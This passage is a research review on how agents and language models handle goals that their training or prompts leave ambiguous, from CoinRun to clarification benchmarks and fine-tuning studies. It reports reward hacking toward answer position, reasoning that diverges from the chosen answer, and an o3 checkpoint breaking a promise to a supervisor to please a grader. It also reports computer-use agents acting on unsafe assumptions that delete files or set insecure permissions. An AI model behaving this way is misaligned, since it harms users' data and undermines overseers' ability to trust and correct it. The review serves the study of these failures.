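Armstrong and colleagues first trained the agent on ordinary levels, where it learned which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 altered levels without receiving rewards, moving mostly right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand side, and the other to getting the coin.

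The "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two candidate rewards, without knowing which was right. The full version instead showed a person two images, each typical of a high score under one candidate, and the person picked the one that matched the intended goal, which gave the agent one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on altered levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

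The researchers tested each agent on altered levels, with 50,000 levels for the standard and full ACE agents:

| Agent | Used unlabelled altered levels | Human choice | Reached the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always moving right | No | None | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | No | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | Yes | None | 65.42% |
| Full ACE agent | Yes | One bit | 71.70% |

An agent that only moves right, with or without jumping, reaches the coin in more than half the levels. The standard agent does so 3.63 percentage points more often, but this doesn't show that it was pursuing the coin, since it also avoids monsters and gets stuck less often. The full agent beats the right-moving agent by 16.20 points, which Armstrong and colleagues describe as a more than fourfold improvement on the standard agent's lead. The standard agent reached the coin in 59.13% of levels and the full agent in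 71.70%, so the full agent still missed it more than a quarter of the time.

Individual runs are better evidence that the goal changed. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent, but the ACE agent turned back to get the coin. An agent that had only become better at dodging monsters would have no reason to turn around.

The prudent agent gains more than 6 points over the standard agent without any human choice. Averaging the rewards is still a compromise. If touching the coin ends the level, as it did for Langosco and colleagues, the agent can satisfy both rewards only by going to the wall first and then returning to the coin. That is riskier than going straight for the coin, and might explain part of the gap between the prudent and full agents.

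### What the ACE comparison leaves open

Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agents had experience of the altered levels. The full agent trained for only 100,000 extra steps, compared with 200 million in the original training, but those steps took place on the kind of level used in the test. A fairer comparison would give the standard agent the same extra steps, with a reward for reaching the right-hand side. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of the new goal from the effect of practice. Armstrong and colleagues also describe training only one standard agent. Testing it on 50,000 levels makes the error in its score tiny, but doesn't show how much the score would vary with a different random seed.

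According to the abstract, ACE uses no new reward information in the new environment. That is true of the prudent agent, but the full agent gets one bit of information about the reward when a human chooses between the two candidates. One bit is enough only if the intended goal is one of those two. Ordinary CoinRun levels fit more than two goals, and a person shown two wrong candidates would need some way to reject both. Armstrong and colleagues expect later agents to make the choice themselves. But the training rewards fit both candidates equally well, so such an agent would need another source of information, such as knowledge of what people usually want.

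The experiment also lacks a control as a test of ambiguity detection. ACE produced two rewards for levels that the designers knew to be ambiguous, but they reported no run in which the coin was placed at random during the rewarded training, which would have made the goal clear. In such a run, a good detector should find only one reward, or two that agree. A method that always returns two different rewards would do just as well on the altered levels, but it would raise a false alarm whenever the goal was clear.

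Outsiders can't easily run that control, because the algorithm is proprietary and the paper doesn't explain how it derives the two rewards. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues published a method under the same name in 2025, but they tested it on classification tasks, so their results don't show how the rewards were derived in CoinRun.

### Later work on when to ask

Some recent methods need far fewer queries than uninformed asking, though in easier settings. *Ask to Learn* (2026) studies an agent that has a fixed set of past data and can query a collaborator. The agent starts with a class of candidate policies, narrows it in stages and asks where an answer would best separate those that remain. To certify a nearly optimal policy, it needed 3 to 22 times fewer queries than methods that spread queries evenly or according to how well the data covered each situation. The random baseline did well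 in CoinRun because the signals it was compared with had no connection to the choice between goals. An agent with explicit candidates, like the two rewards in ACE, could in principle ask where they disagree.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) reports that a learned policy for requesting human intervention beat threshold-based rules. In simulations, robots using the learned policy explored a larger area, recovered faster and made more progress per request. However, the simulations modelled how expert and novice users intervene, and the robot's goal was never ambiguous. The results show that a robot can time its requests well when its designer knows what kind of trouble to expect.

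Benjamin Plaut, who co-wrote the CoinRun study, has also worked on the theory. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025) considers an agent that can query a mentor and must never make a disastrous mistake. In general, any algorithm either queries the mentor on a steady share of steps forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, there is an algorithm whose query rate and performance shortfall both approach zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds rewards for doing the task well and assumes no prior knowledge of the environment. Its bound on the shortfall grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is a serious limitation for an agent that sees 64×64 colour images, since each has 12,288 dimensions.

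The positive result also assumes that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar inputs, and in CoinRun this depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Two screens may differ only in the few pixels of a coin behind the agent, yet the expert would go left on one and right on the other. The screens are nearly identical in pixels, and the distance between them would be zero in features that omit the coin, as Trinh and colleagues believe the weak agent's features do. An agent that relied on such features and had learned the correct move for one screen would have no reason to ask about the other.

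## Ambiguous examples and instructions in a language model's prompt

Unlike a CoinRun agent, a language model that learns a task from examples in its prompt can still read those examples when it answers, so it could in principle notice that they fit two goals. It could then tell the user, ask a question or list the possibilities. But the two tests closest to the cow and camel problem accept only one of two answers, so they don't allow any of these responses.

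### AmbiBench

Each sentence in AmbiBench, a 2022 benchmark by Tamkin and colleagues, has two features that could determine its label. Its six tasks form three pairs. In one pair, the label depends either on whether the sentence has a human subject or on whether it mentions an indoor location, so a sentence about a researcher in a museum and one about a bear in a meadow get different labels under either rule.

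In the first experiment, people and models saw two labelled sentences, one for each label, and had to label a third. Two features explained the example labels equally well, so only the instruction could show which one to use. One version of the instruction named the feature, and the other replaced its name with "category withheld". When the instruction named the feature, people made no errors on five of the six tasks, and OpenAI's best models at the time did almost as well. Without the feature's name, people and many of the models got about 50% right.

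Tamkin and colleagues attribute the 50% to random choice. But if the third sentence always separated the two features, a consistent preference for one feature would give the same average. Someone who always sorted by human subject, for example, would get one task in the pair entirely right and the other entirely wrong. People seem to have had such a preference for negation, since they scored 100% on the negation task without knowing what to look for.

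In the second experiment, the number of labelled examples rose from zero to 20 and the features varied at random. If the features vary independently and evenly, each example after the first has a 50% chance of showing which one determines the label, so after five examples the task is still ambiguous only about 6% of the time ($0.5^4$). The best model outperformed the human participants, but all the models fell well short of an ideal learner, which guesses until the examples make the task clear and then makes no mistakes. Models needed both large scale and training on human feedback to match people. Further training on a few ambiguous examples helped models with new ambiguous tasks, while training on unambiguous ones did not.

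These models are long out of date. AmbiBench measures how well a learner uses evidence that resolves an ambiguity, but not whether the learner notices when that evidence is missing, because X and Y are the only valid answers. Some weaker models gave other answers, such as Z, but they were probably failing to follow the format.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts that are ambiguous about what a person wants. Each prompt describes a user's past choices between two AI tools or services, and the chosen option always combines the same value with the same style. For example, a user might always prefer an option that reflects universalism and uses formal language to one that reflects justice and uses informal language. The test question then swaps the styles, so the user must choose between universalism with informal language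 and justice with formal language.

The benchmark uses 11 values, including fidelity, tradition and not harming others. For the styles, a language model suggested contrasts, such as formal or first-name address, and the researchers kept the 20 that crowdworkers rated as suitably superficial, neutral and widely applicable. They then wrote scenarios in eight areas, including healthcare and finance. Each area has 50 combinations of values and styles, and each combination is tested at three prompt lengths (5, 20 or 40 past choices) with 10 questions per length, for a total of $50 \times 8 \times 3 \times 10 = 12{,}000$ questions.

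Nine models followed the value in 30% of cases on average. The table ranks the models by their share with the standard prompt. It also gives their shares with an explicit instruction to generalise from the value and with a request to reason step by step:

| Model | Standard prompt | Told to follow the value | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
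| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Overall, larger models followed the value slightly less often than smaller ones, but the smaller model scored higher in only three of the five within-family comparisons. The explicit instruction raised the average to 0.33, still well below the 0.50 that random answers would give. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.25, apparently because the models' reasoning often focused on surface features. Models followed the value of tradition in 51% of cases and the value of universalism in 42%. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

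The number of examples made almost no difference: the rate was 0.31 with 5 examples and 0.30 with 20 or 40. This is what one would expect when the correlation is complete. Let $V$ be the hypothesis that the user chooses by value, $S$ the hypothesis that the user chooses by style, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the past choices. Then

$$\frac{P(V \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)}{P(S \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)} = \frac{P(V)}{P(S)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid V)}{P(x_i \mid S)}$$

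If both hypotheses predict every choice equally well, each factor in the product is 1 and the odds don't change. The score therefore reflects the model's prior assumptions about people. Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly suggest viewing their results as a test of the models' inductive biases.

### Two models that both score 0.30

The prompt ends with an instruction to answer only "Option A" or "Option B". The researchers limited replies to 10 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If they couldn't extract either option from a reply, they treated it as missing data, which happened about 3% of the time. If a model had replied that the examples didn't settle the question, the results would not have included that reply.

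Suppose a confident model and a doubtful model both score 0.30 on this test. The confident model answers by whichever feature stands out in each question, which is the style in 70% of questions and the value in 30%. It is almost certain of every answer and never notices that the examples have a second reading. The doubtful model notices that both readings fit, but rates style as the more likely one. It gives the style option a probability of 70% on every question, so its answers follow the value 30% of the time. In an open conversation, it would explain that it couldn't tell what the user cared about.

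The benchmark gives both models the same score because it is a forced choice. It measures which reading a model follows by default, so the doubtful model's awareness of the ambiguity doesn't affect its score. Recording probabilities would distinguish these two models, but it wouldn't reliably show whether other models noticed the ambiguity. A model that noticed it might still pick the likelier option every time, and one that didn't might be unsure because the descriptions were hard to follow.

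Allowing a third answer, that the examples don't settle the matter, would make the test more informative. The test would then also need questions with the original pairing, where both readings favour the same option, to detect a model that gives the third answer to every question.

### Is following the style a mistake?

Ashkinaze and colleagues motivate the benchmark with a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that learned only to recommend family doctors could steer the patient away from a specialist who explains things well. Following philosophical work on desire, the researchers treat values as things people want to want when they reflect, and styles as things people happen to like. Getting a value wrong is therefore usually worse than getting a style wrong, so an assistant has good reason to lean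 towards the value when the evidence is balanced.

However, the assistant only has to predict which option this user would be more likely to choose. The past choices support both readings equally, and people do sometimes choose by style. The choices also fit a user who cares about both, in which case the test question is about which matters more. Each option also reflects a value, so picking the "wrong" one is hardly a moral failure, since the assistant might favour correcting past errors over avoiding harm.

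Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-aligned choice isn't always the reasonable prediction, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores. Their three studies with people checked the materials. In one, participants who had been told which value a user preferred predicted the matching option 91% of the time. Nobody tested people on the swapped questions, so there is no human score to compare with 0.30. With the standard prompt, following the style is better described as a bias than an error.

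With the explicit instruction, however, following the style is wrong, because the instruction specifies which reading to use. The models still followed the style about two thirds of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the models have trouble inferring which value lies behind a set of choices, since they did well in a separate check that named the values. If so, many of these models may never have detected two readings, much like the maze agents that picked the yellow gem because they couldn't detect the red line.

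### Recognising ambiguity without mentioning it

Language models can recognise that a question is ambiguous when asked about it, yet still answer the question without seeking clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, the answer to who played Annie depends on the version of the film. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised about 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, the models nearly always answered it. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

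A lack of questions is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware of an ambiguity. But the direct test probably overstates awareness, because the model is told what to look for. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct answers came from a general tendency to answer "ambiguous". GPT-4 had the opposite bias, classifying roughly 90% of the clear questions correctly but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones. The models tested are also old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the newest.

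Measuring a model's confidence doesn't reliably detect ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that standard uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the model answered incorrectly. A model can settle on one interpretation and give the same answer every time, so a method that checks whether repeated answers agree will find little uncertainty. Asking the model to state its own uncertainty worked better for some models.

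### Removing information from long tasks

Agents that carry out long tasks have more ways to respond, since researchers can give them a tool for asking the user. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took well-specified tasks from three existing benchmarks and removed information from them in a controlled way. A language model first splits each request into pieces that concern the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. It then rates how critical each piece is and how easily an agent could guess it, and ranks the pieces by

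$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

The researchers remove one or two pieces of information from a task, then run agents on the result several times. If the agents always fail, the missing information is critical. If they sometimes succeed, its absence makes the outcome unreliable. If they always succeed, they could evidently infer it. The researchers also discard changes that just create a different task. For example, removing the age range from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves a clear request for all users. The final set has 285 altered tasks.

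On 100 of these tasks, which involve using various software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could. It had solved all of the original versions. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. A model's rate of asking can vary with the task and the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs on the tool-use tasks but only 11% on software repair. It asked 266 questions over 300 runs when the prompt described the user as waiting to help, compared with 124 when the prompt described a busy executive.

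Pu and colleagues point out that LHAW tests missing information, not requests with several valid interpretations. A gap may be easier to notice than an ambiguity. The benchmark deletes details, but when Pu and colleagues instead replaced them with vague phrases such as "the file", agents often made confident but wrong assumptions.

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues directly compared missing and ambiguous goals using newer models (two versions of GPT-5.6, two of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3). They ran each model in four harnesses, the software that manages an agent's context and tools. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with one harness and 8.5–10.7% with the others, or about 14% overall. The researchers then estimated how much the success rate would rise if an agent that asked for clarification then did as well as it usually does on the complete task. The estimated gain was 24.1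 percentage points when the goal was missing but only 6.6 when it was ambiguous. The gain can't exceed the share of runs in which agents ask, so they must have asked in at least 24% of the runs with a missing goal. The smaller gain for ambiguous goals suggests that agents asked less often when they had a plausible interpretation, though the gain also depends on which runs they asked in.

In the same study, when the researchers removed a restriction from the request, such as a ban on using certain data, no agent completed a task without breaking that restriction. It is hardly fair to blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody mentioned, unless the situation gave it reason to ask.

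Other recent tests also find that agents ask too little, or about the wrong things. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and 36% of the gaps were ambiguous requests. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61.2% of the gaps and GPT-5.4 about 22.7%. Only 54.3% of each model's questions addressed a real gap. Many gaps can be found only as the agent works. When Claude could read the task but not explore the database, it found 11% of the gaps.

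In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, 55–74% of GPT-5.4's responses to the vaguest research queries, depending on the benchmark, showed no sign that it had recognised anything was missing. It asked a question in 13–18%. The study doesn't give these figures for complete queries, so it is unclear how often the agent asks needlessly. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by labelling each task as underspecified or fully specified and scoring the agent's decision about whether to ask on both kinds.

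People don't always ask for clarification either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) studied dialogues in which one person tells another what to build. When it was unclear which object an instruction referred to, the builders rarely asked and usually acted on a guess. Guessing can be sensible when a mistake is easy to undo.

### Computer-use agents that assume

Guessing is harder to justify when a wrong guess could destroy someone's files. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 90 desktop computer tasks, 30 of which involved ambiguous or incomplete requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies the current folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without reading it, and that script deleted all the files.

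On the 30 ambiguous tasks, the models showed an intention to act on an unsafe assumption in 74.0% of cases on average and carried it out in 42.6%. The intention rate ranged from 56.7% for Claude Opus 4 to 90.0% for DeepSeek-R1. A language model judged the runs, and its verdicts matched human reviewers' about 94% of the time in a sample from the whole benchmark.

The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour, so the 74.0% doesn't estimate how often agents do this in ordinary use. The tasks also have no clear versions that would reveal needless caution. Asking isn't always the best response to ambiguity either. In the script task, the agent could have opened both files and looked.

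Telling the agents to pause and reflect before each step helped a lot in some cases. For Claude Opus 4, it reduced the rate of such intentions across all 90 tasks from 63.3% to 21.1%. But some agents noted a risk in their reasoning and went ahead anyway. One explained that a file-permission setting was insecure, recommended a safer one and then applied the insecure one. A monitor would have had to read the agent's reasoning to detect that it had recognised the problem, but without the actions, that reasoning might have suggested that the agent would stop.

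### Training a model to list the readings

A model can also answer several interpretations of an ambiguous question instead of choosing one or asking for help. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to list up to five interpretations with an answer to each. Suppose a user asks a film database for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers, so the model should write two database queries and explain the difference.

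The training uses reinforcement learning with two rewards. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of correct answers, $\mathcal{P}$ the set of answers the model gives, and $m$ the number of correct answers it finds. For tasks where a computer can check each answer, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{ambiguous}} = \frac{m}{|\mathcal{A}|} \qquad R_{\text{clear}} = \frac{m}{|\mathcal{P}|}$$

If the film question has two correct answers and the model gives only one, it earns 0.5. It also earns 0.5 if it adds a wrong second answer to the correct one on a clear question, so both missed ambiguities and false alarms lower its score.

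After this training, the model found every valid answer to 74.1% of ambiguous database questions. The figure was 3.8% when the researchers only prompted the same model to list interpretations, and 58.8% after ordinary training on example answers. On a different set of databases, the new method reached 49.1% and ordinary training 9.1%, so the new method taught the model more than the patterns in one dataset. Saparina and Lapata also found that sampling many answers from an untrained model didn't recover the different interpretations.

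False alarms were still common. On clear database questions, 74.7% of the model's answers were correct. On clear questions about a passage of text, only 40.7% were correct, compared with 40.6% before training. The model included the correct answer to these questions about 91% of the time, so it was evidently still adding interpretations they didn't need. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, extra interpretations are better than silently committing to a wrong one. That is reasonable if users read the list, but a model that offers alternatives for most clear questions gives them little indication of which questions are ambiguous.

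## Language models trained on data that fits two goals

When a model answers a question, it can reread examples in its prompt but not the examples it was fine-tuned on (fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a model's weights). In several experiments from 2026, researchers fine-tuned models on examples that fit two goals and measured which goal the models followed. Separate research examines whether models can describe what they learned from fine-tuning.

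### Maths questions whose answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into questions with four options. They made two versions of the 1,266 training questions, one with the correct answer always at A and one with the positions shuffled. They then trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for choosing the correct option and using the right format. In the first version, the goals of solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward. The test used 135 new questions with shuffled positions, so the two goals required different answers on about three quarters of them.

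Many models learned to choose A. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the test questions right. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, roughly what guessing would give. After training on shuffled positions, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 26% of the time and got 82% right.

Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly resisted, possibly because a model that already solves nearly every problem earns nearly the full reward from the start, so training has little to change. But size doesn't reliably prevent this kind of learning. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined three Tülu 3 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data. All three learned accidental correlations in it. For example, they left out the usual introductory sentence when a prompt contained the phrase "Write a Python function".

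The tendency to choose A sometimes spread beyond maths. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average, up from 27%. Mishra and colleagues asked the model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This was a single prompt, but swapping the options shows the model was responding to their position.

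Another 200 training steps with shuffled positions corrected some models' behaviour on maths, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the non-maths questions. Although the extra training showed which goal was right for maths problems, these two models didn't apply that goal to other subjects.

### Correct reasoning beside the wrong letter

The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option. In one question, juice box B costs 5 dollars more than box A, box C costs 7 dollars more than box A, and the task is to find how much more box C costs than box B. Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out a difference of 2 dollars (option D) but then chose option A (3 dollars). Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling, and measure it as the share of all test questions on which the reasoning reaches the correct answer but the chosen option is wrong.

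They used two checks. One compares the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and the other asks a language model to judge whether the reasoning supports the correct solution. The table gives average rates in per cent:

| Model | Judge, after shuffled training | Judge, after always-A training | Number check, after always-A training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 42.7 | 28.6 |
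| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 | 65.9 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.2 | 29.1 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.1 | 26.9 | 9.9 |

A model that always chose A would be wrong on about 75% of the questions, so the judge's 65.9% for Qwen2.5-3B is close to the maximum. The number check gives less than a third of that, so the true rate is quite uncertain. But both rates are much higher than after shuffled training, so Qwen2.5-3B clearly kept much of its ability to solve the problems.

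A model can retain that ability without being aware of the ambiguity. The reward depended on the chosen letter and the format, so training did little to change how the model did arithmetic. In the juice box example, the reasoning solves the problem without mentioning the options or the possibility that training had rewarded two different rules. The order of training may also have helped separate the reasoning from the choice. The models first learned to give only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed by a letter. They could therefore have learned to choose A before they learned to reason first.

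A monitor could still flag a question when the reasoning and the chosen letter disagree, treating them like the two heads of a DivDis classifier. But Gemma 3 1B had a mismatch rate of 31.1% even after shuffled training, when the goal was clear. Some of those mismatches may be the judge's mistakes, but a monitor that relied on the same judge would still raise false alarms on those questions.

### A cue that triggers a search

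An agent can also learn the wrong reason for using a tool, and the error may not show in its final answers. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for Python. Every factual question included an irrelevant cue, such as a tag that looked like a web index number. The training data therefore fitted "search when the question is factual" and "search when the cue is present" equally well.

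The researchers then added the tag to a set of school maths problems. The search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so checking only the answers would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

Attaching programming-related cues to the maths problems in training had little effect on how often the agent used Python for factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent may never have learned a strong habit of using Python for the cues to trigger, since its accuracy during training stayed roughly flat on maths while rising from about 45% to 75% on factual questions. When they attached the programming cues to the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer, unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 points, so a cue's meaning seems to matter too.

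They also varied how consistently one of the cues coincided with searching. On the harder maths set, the cue raised the search rate by 21.7 points at 100% correlation, 11.7 at 80% and 0 at 70%. The habit persisted despite a substantial share of exceptions, whereas in CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. But Yang and colleagues trained each version only once, so the sharp drop between 80% and 70% may not be reliable.

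Penalising each tool call that a language model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the extra searches. The penalty resolves the ambiguity from outside by marking which calls are wrong, so the agent does not have to notice it.

### Dispatch

In the maths and search experiments, the designers left the goal the model learned to chance and its existing habits. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried to influence it in advance. In their fictional Dispatch setting, a model assigns trading runs to ships' crews. It can follow a charter, which excludes unqualified crews and then favours those with the fewest runs that year, or maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The charter's rules don't depend on price, so the researchers could make the two goals agree or conflict by changing only the crews' quotes.

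The researchers first trained models on synthetic memos, manuals, incident reports and other ordinary paperwork about dispatchers who followed the charter or dispatchers who maximised profit. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between initial training and fine-tuning. Control models were trained on unrelated text instead. After some general training in following instructions, every model was trained on 8,192 example assignments in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of crew. In the test, the two goals led to different choices.

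The table shows the percentage of choices by GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, that followed the charter and the percentage that maximised profit. In the remaining cases, the model chose another crew or gave a reply that the researchers' program couldn't read.

| Documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% of examples favour profit | 2% of examples favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
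| Unrelated | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Profit | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

When all the training examples were ambiguous, the documents largely determined which goal the model followed. But replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit reduced charter-following from 90% to 13%. Training on about a billion tokens of documents instead of 190 million raised the 13% only to 17%. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition.

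Baines and colleagues treat this as evidence that midtraining is fragile, which is fair if the designer wanted the charter and the 164 examples were mistakes. But only those examples help to distinguish the two goals. The other 8,028 fit both equally well, like the past choices in the Deep Value Benchmark. A learner that treats its examples as correct should therefore move towards profit. A similar sensitivity was welcome in CoinRun, but if a few examples can correct a wrong goal, a few bad ones can also replace the goal the designer intended.

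After training on purely ambiguous examples, the charter-trained model kept following the charter even when that meant choosing a much more expensive crew. After training that included the 2% of conflicting examples that favored profit, it followed the charter less often as the extra cost rose. Its mixed choices therefore seem to reflect a trade-off between the goals rather than doubt.

In another experiment, midtraining only partly filled a different gap in the examples. The charter has seven rules that can decide between crews, but the examples demonstrated only five, so they were compatible with both a five-rule and a seven-rule charter. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 53% of the time with midtraining on documents about the charter and 19% of the time without it.

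### Documents that explain a preference

Baines and colleagues built on *Model Spec Midtraining* by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), which they credit with first showing that training a model on documents before fine-tuning can improve how it generalises from the fine-tuning. A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave. In one of that paper's experiments, which Baines and colleagues approximately reproduced, some models were first trained on documents that connected cream cheese with affordability, and others on documents that connected it with America. Fine-tuning then taught the models to favour cream cheese. The fine-tuning data fit either value, so the experiment tested whether the earlier documents would determine which one the models learned.

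The documents might also make a model more pro-American by themselves, without affecting how it interprets the fine-tuning. To separate these effects, Baines and colleagues measured a trait $T$, such as pro-American sentiment, with and without the documents ($D$) and the fine-tuning ($F$), and calculated

$$T(D,F) - T(\text{no }D,F) - T(D,\text{no }F) + T(\text{no }D,\text{no }F)$$

The result is zero if the documents raise the trait by the same amount with or without fine-tuning, and positive if they raise it more with fine-tuning. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the strongest effect for America but none for affordability.

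The documents gave more protection against conflicting examples in a second reproduction, which tested whether agents would take harmful actions. After being trained on the documents and fine-tuned with no conflicting examples, Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in 6% of cases. With 2% conflicting examples, the rate was 31%, compared with 65% for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. With 20%, it was 67%, about the same as before any of this training.

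### Stated views and reasoning traces

Asking the Dispatch models about the charter would not have revealed the change in their behaviour. Baines and colleagues compared the two charter-trained models that chose by the charter 90% and 13% of the time. Both scored almost the same on a quiz about the charter's rules, recited about as many rules when asked how they would choose a crew, and expressed similar preferences for following rules over making a profit. The examples evidently changed the models' assignments but not their answers, which still reflected the documents.

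The researchers also trained a version of Gemma 4 that reasoned before choosing, using reinforcement learning on the ambiguous assignments. It often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could have seen only in the documents, and then chose the most profitable crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. The quotations show that it could still recall the charter. To show that it had noticed the ambiguity, it would have to recognise in its reasoning that the charter and profit now favoured different crews, and that its training examples hadn't shown which to prefer.

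Some models reason explicitly about a conflict between two goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies an ambiguity that can arise in any reinforcement learning. A grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, normally rewards what the developer intends. When it does, a model that aims to score well with the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what the developer wants.

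To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite claims about what the grader rewards. They tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader had grown during training.

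The late checkpoint often made the choice explicit in its reasoning, and it could acknowledge the conflict and still side with the grader. This comes closer to noticing two goals than anything in the maths or Dispatch experiments. But the documents had described what each side wanted, so the model only had to recognise a conflict between known preferences. Højmark and colleagues didn't test whether the model knew that its original training fitted both goals.

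### Reporting what fine-tuning taught

There is better evidence that models can report the behaviour they learned. This research began with *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025), which showed that fine-tuned models can describe behaviours that their training demonstrated but never described, according to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Bozoukov and colleagues used the same three settings, training one model to prefer risky gambles, one to write insecure code, and others to manipulate someone into saying a particular word.

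They then asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. They classed 100% of the gambling model's answers as self-aware, along with 82–85% of the coding model's and 56–72% of the word-game models'. These answers may not require much knowledge of training, since adding one fixed vector to a model's internal activations produced similar rates without the fine-tuning. A single change of this kind might make a model both choose risky gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. One of the questions also included the claim that the model's training had favoured a particular kind of gamble, which left no option to answer that the training was ambiguous.

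Models can also take much longer to develop accurate reports of their behaviour than to develop the behaviour itself. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences over five attributes, such as a washing machine's noise and price. They used a model's choices to estimate the weight it gave each attribute, then asked the model to state those weights.

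Early in training, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated weights correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to report its preferences. Smaller models in the same family learned to make the choices but not to describe them accurately. A model that reports no ambiguity may therefore be unable to report anything it has learned.

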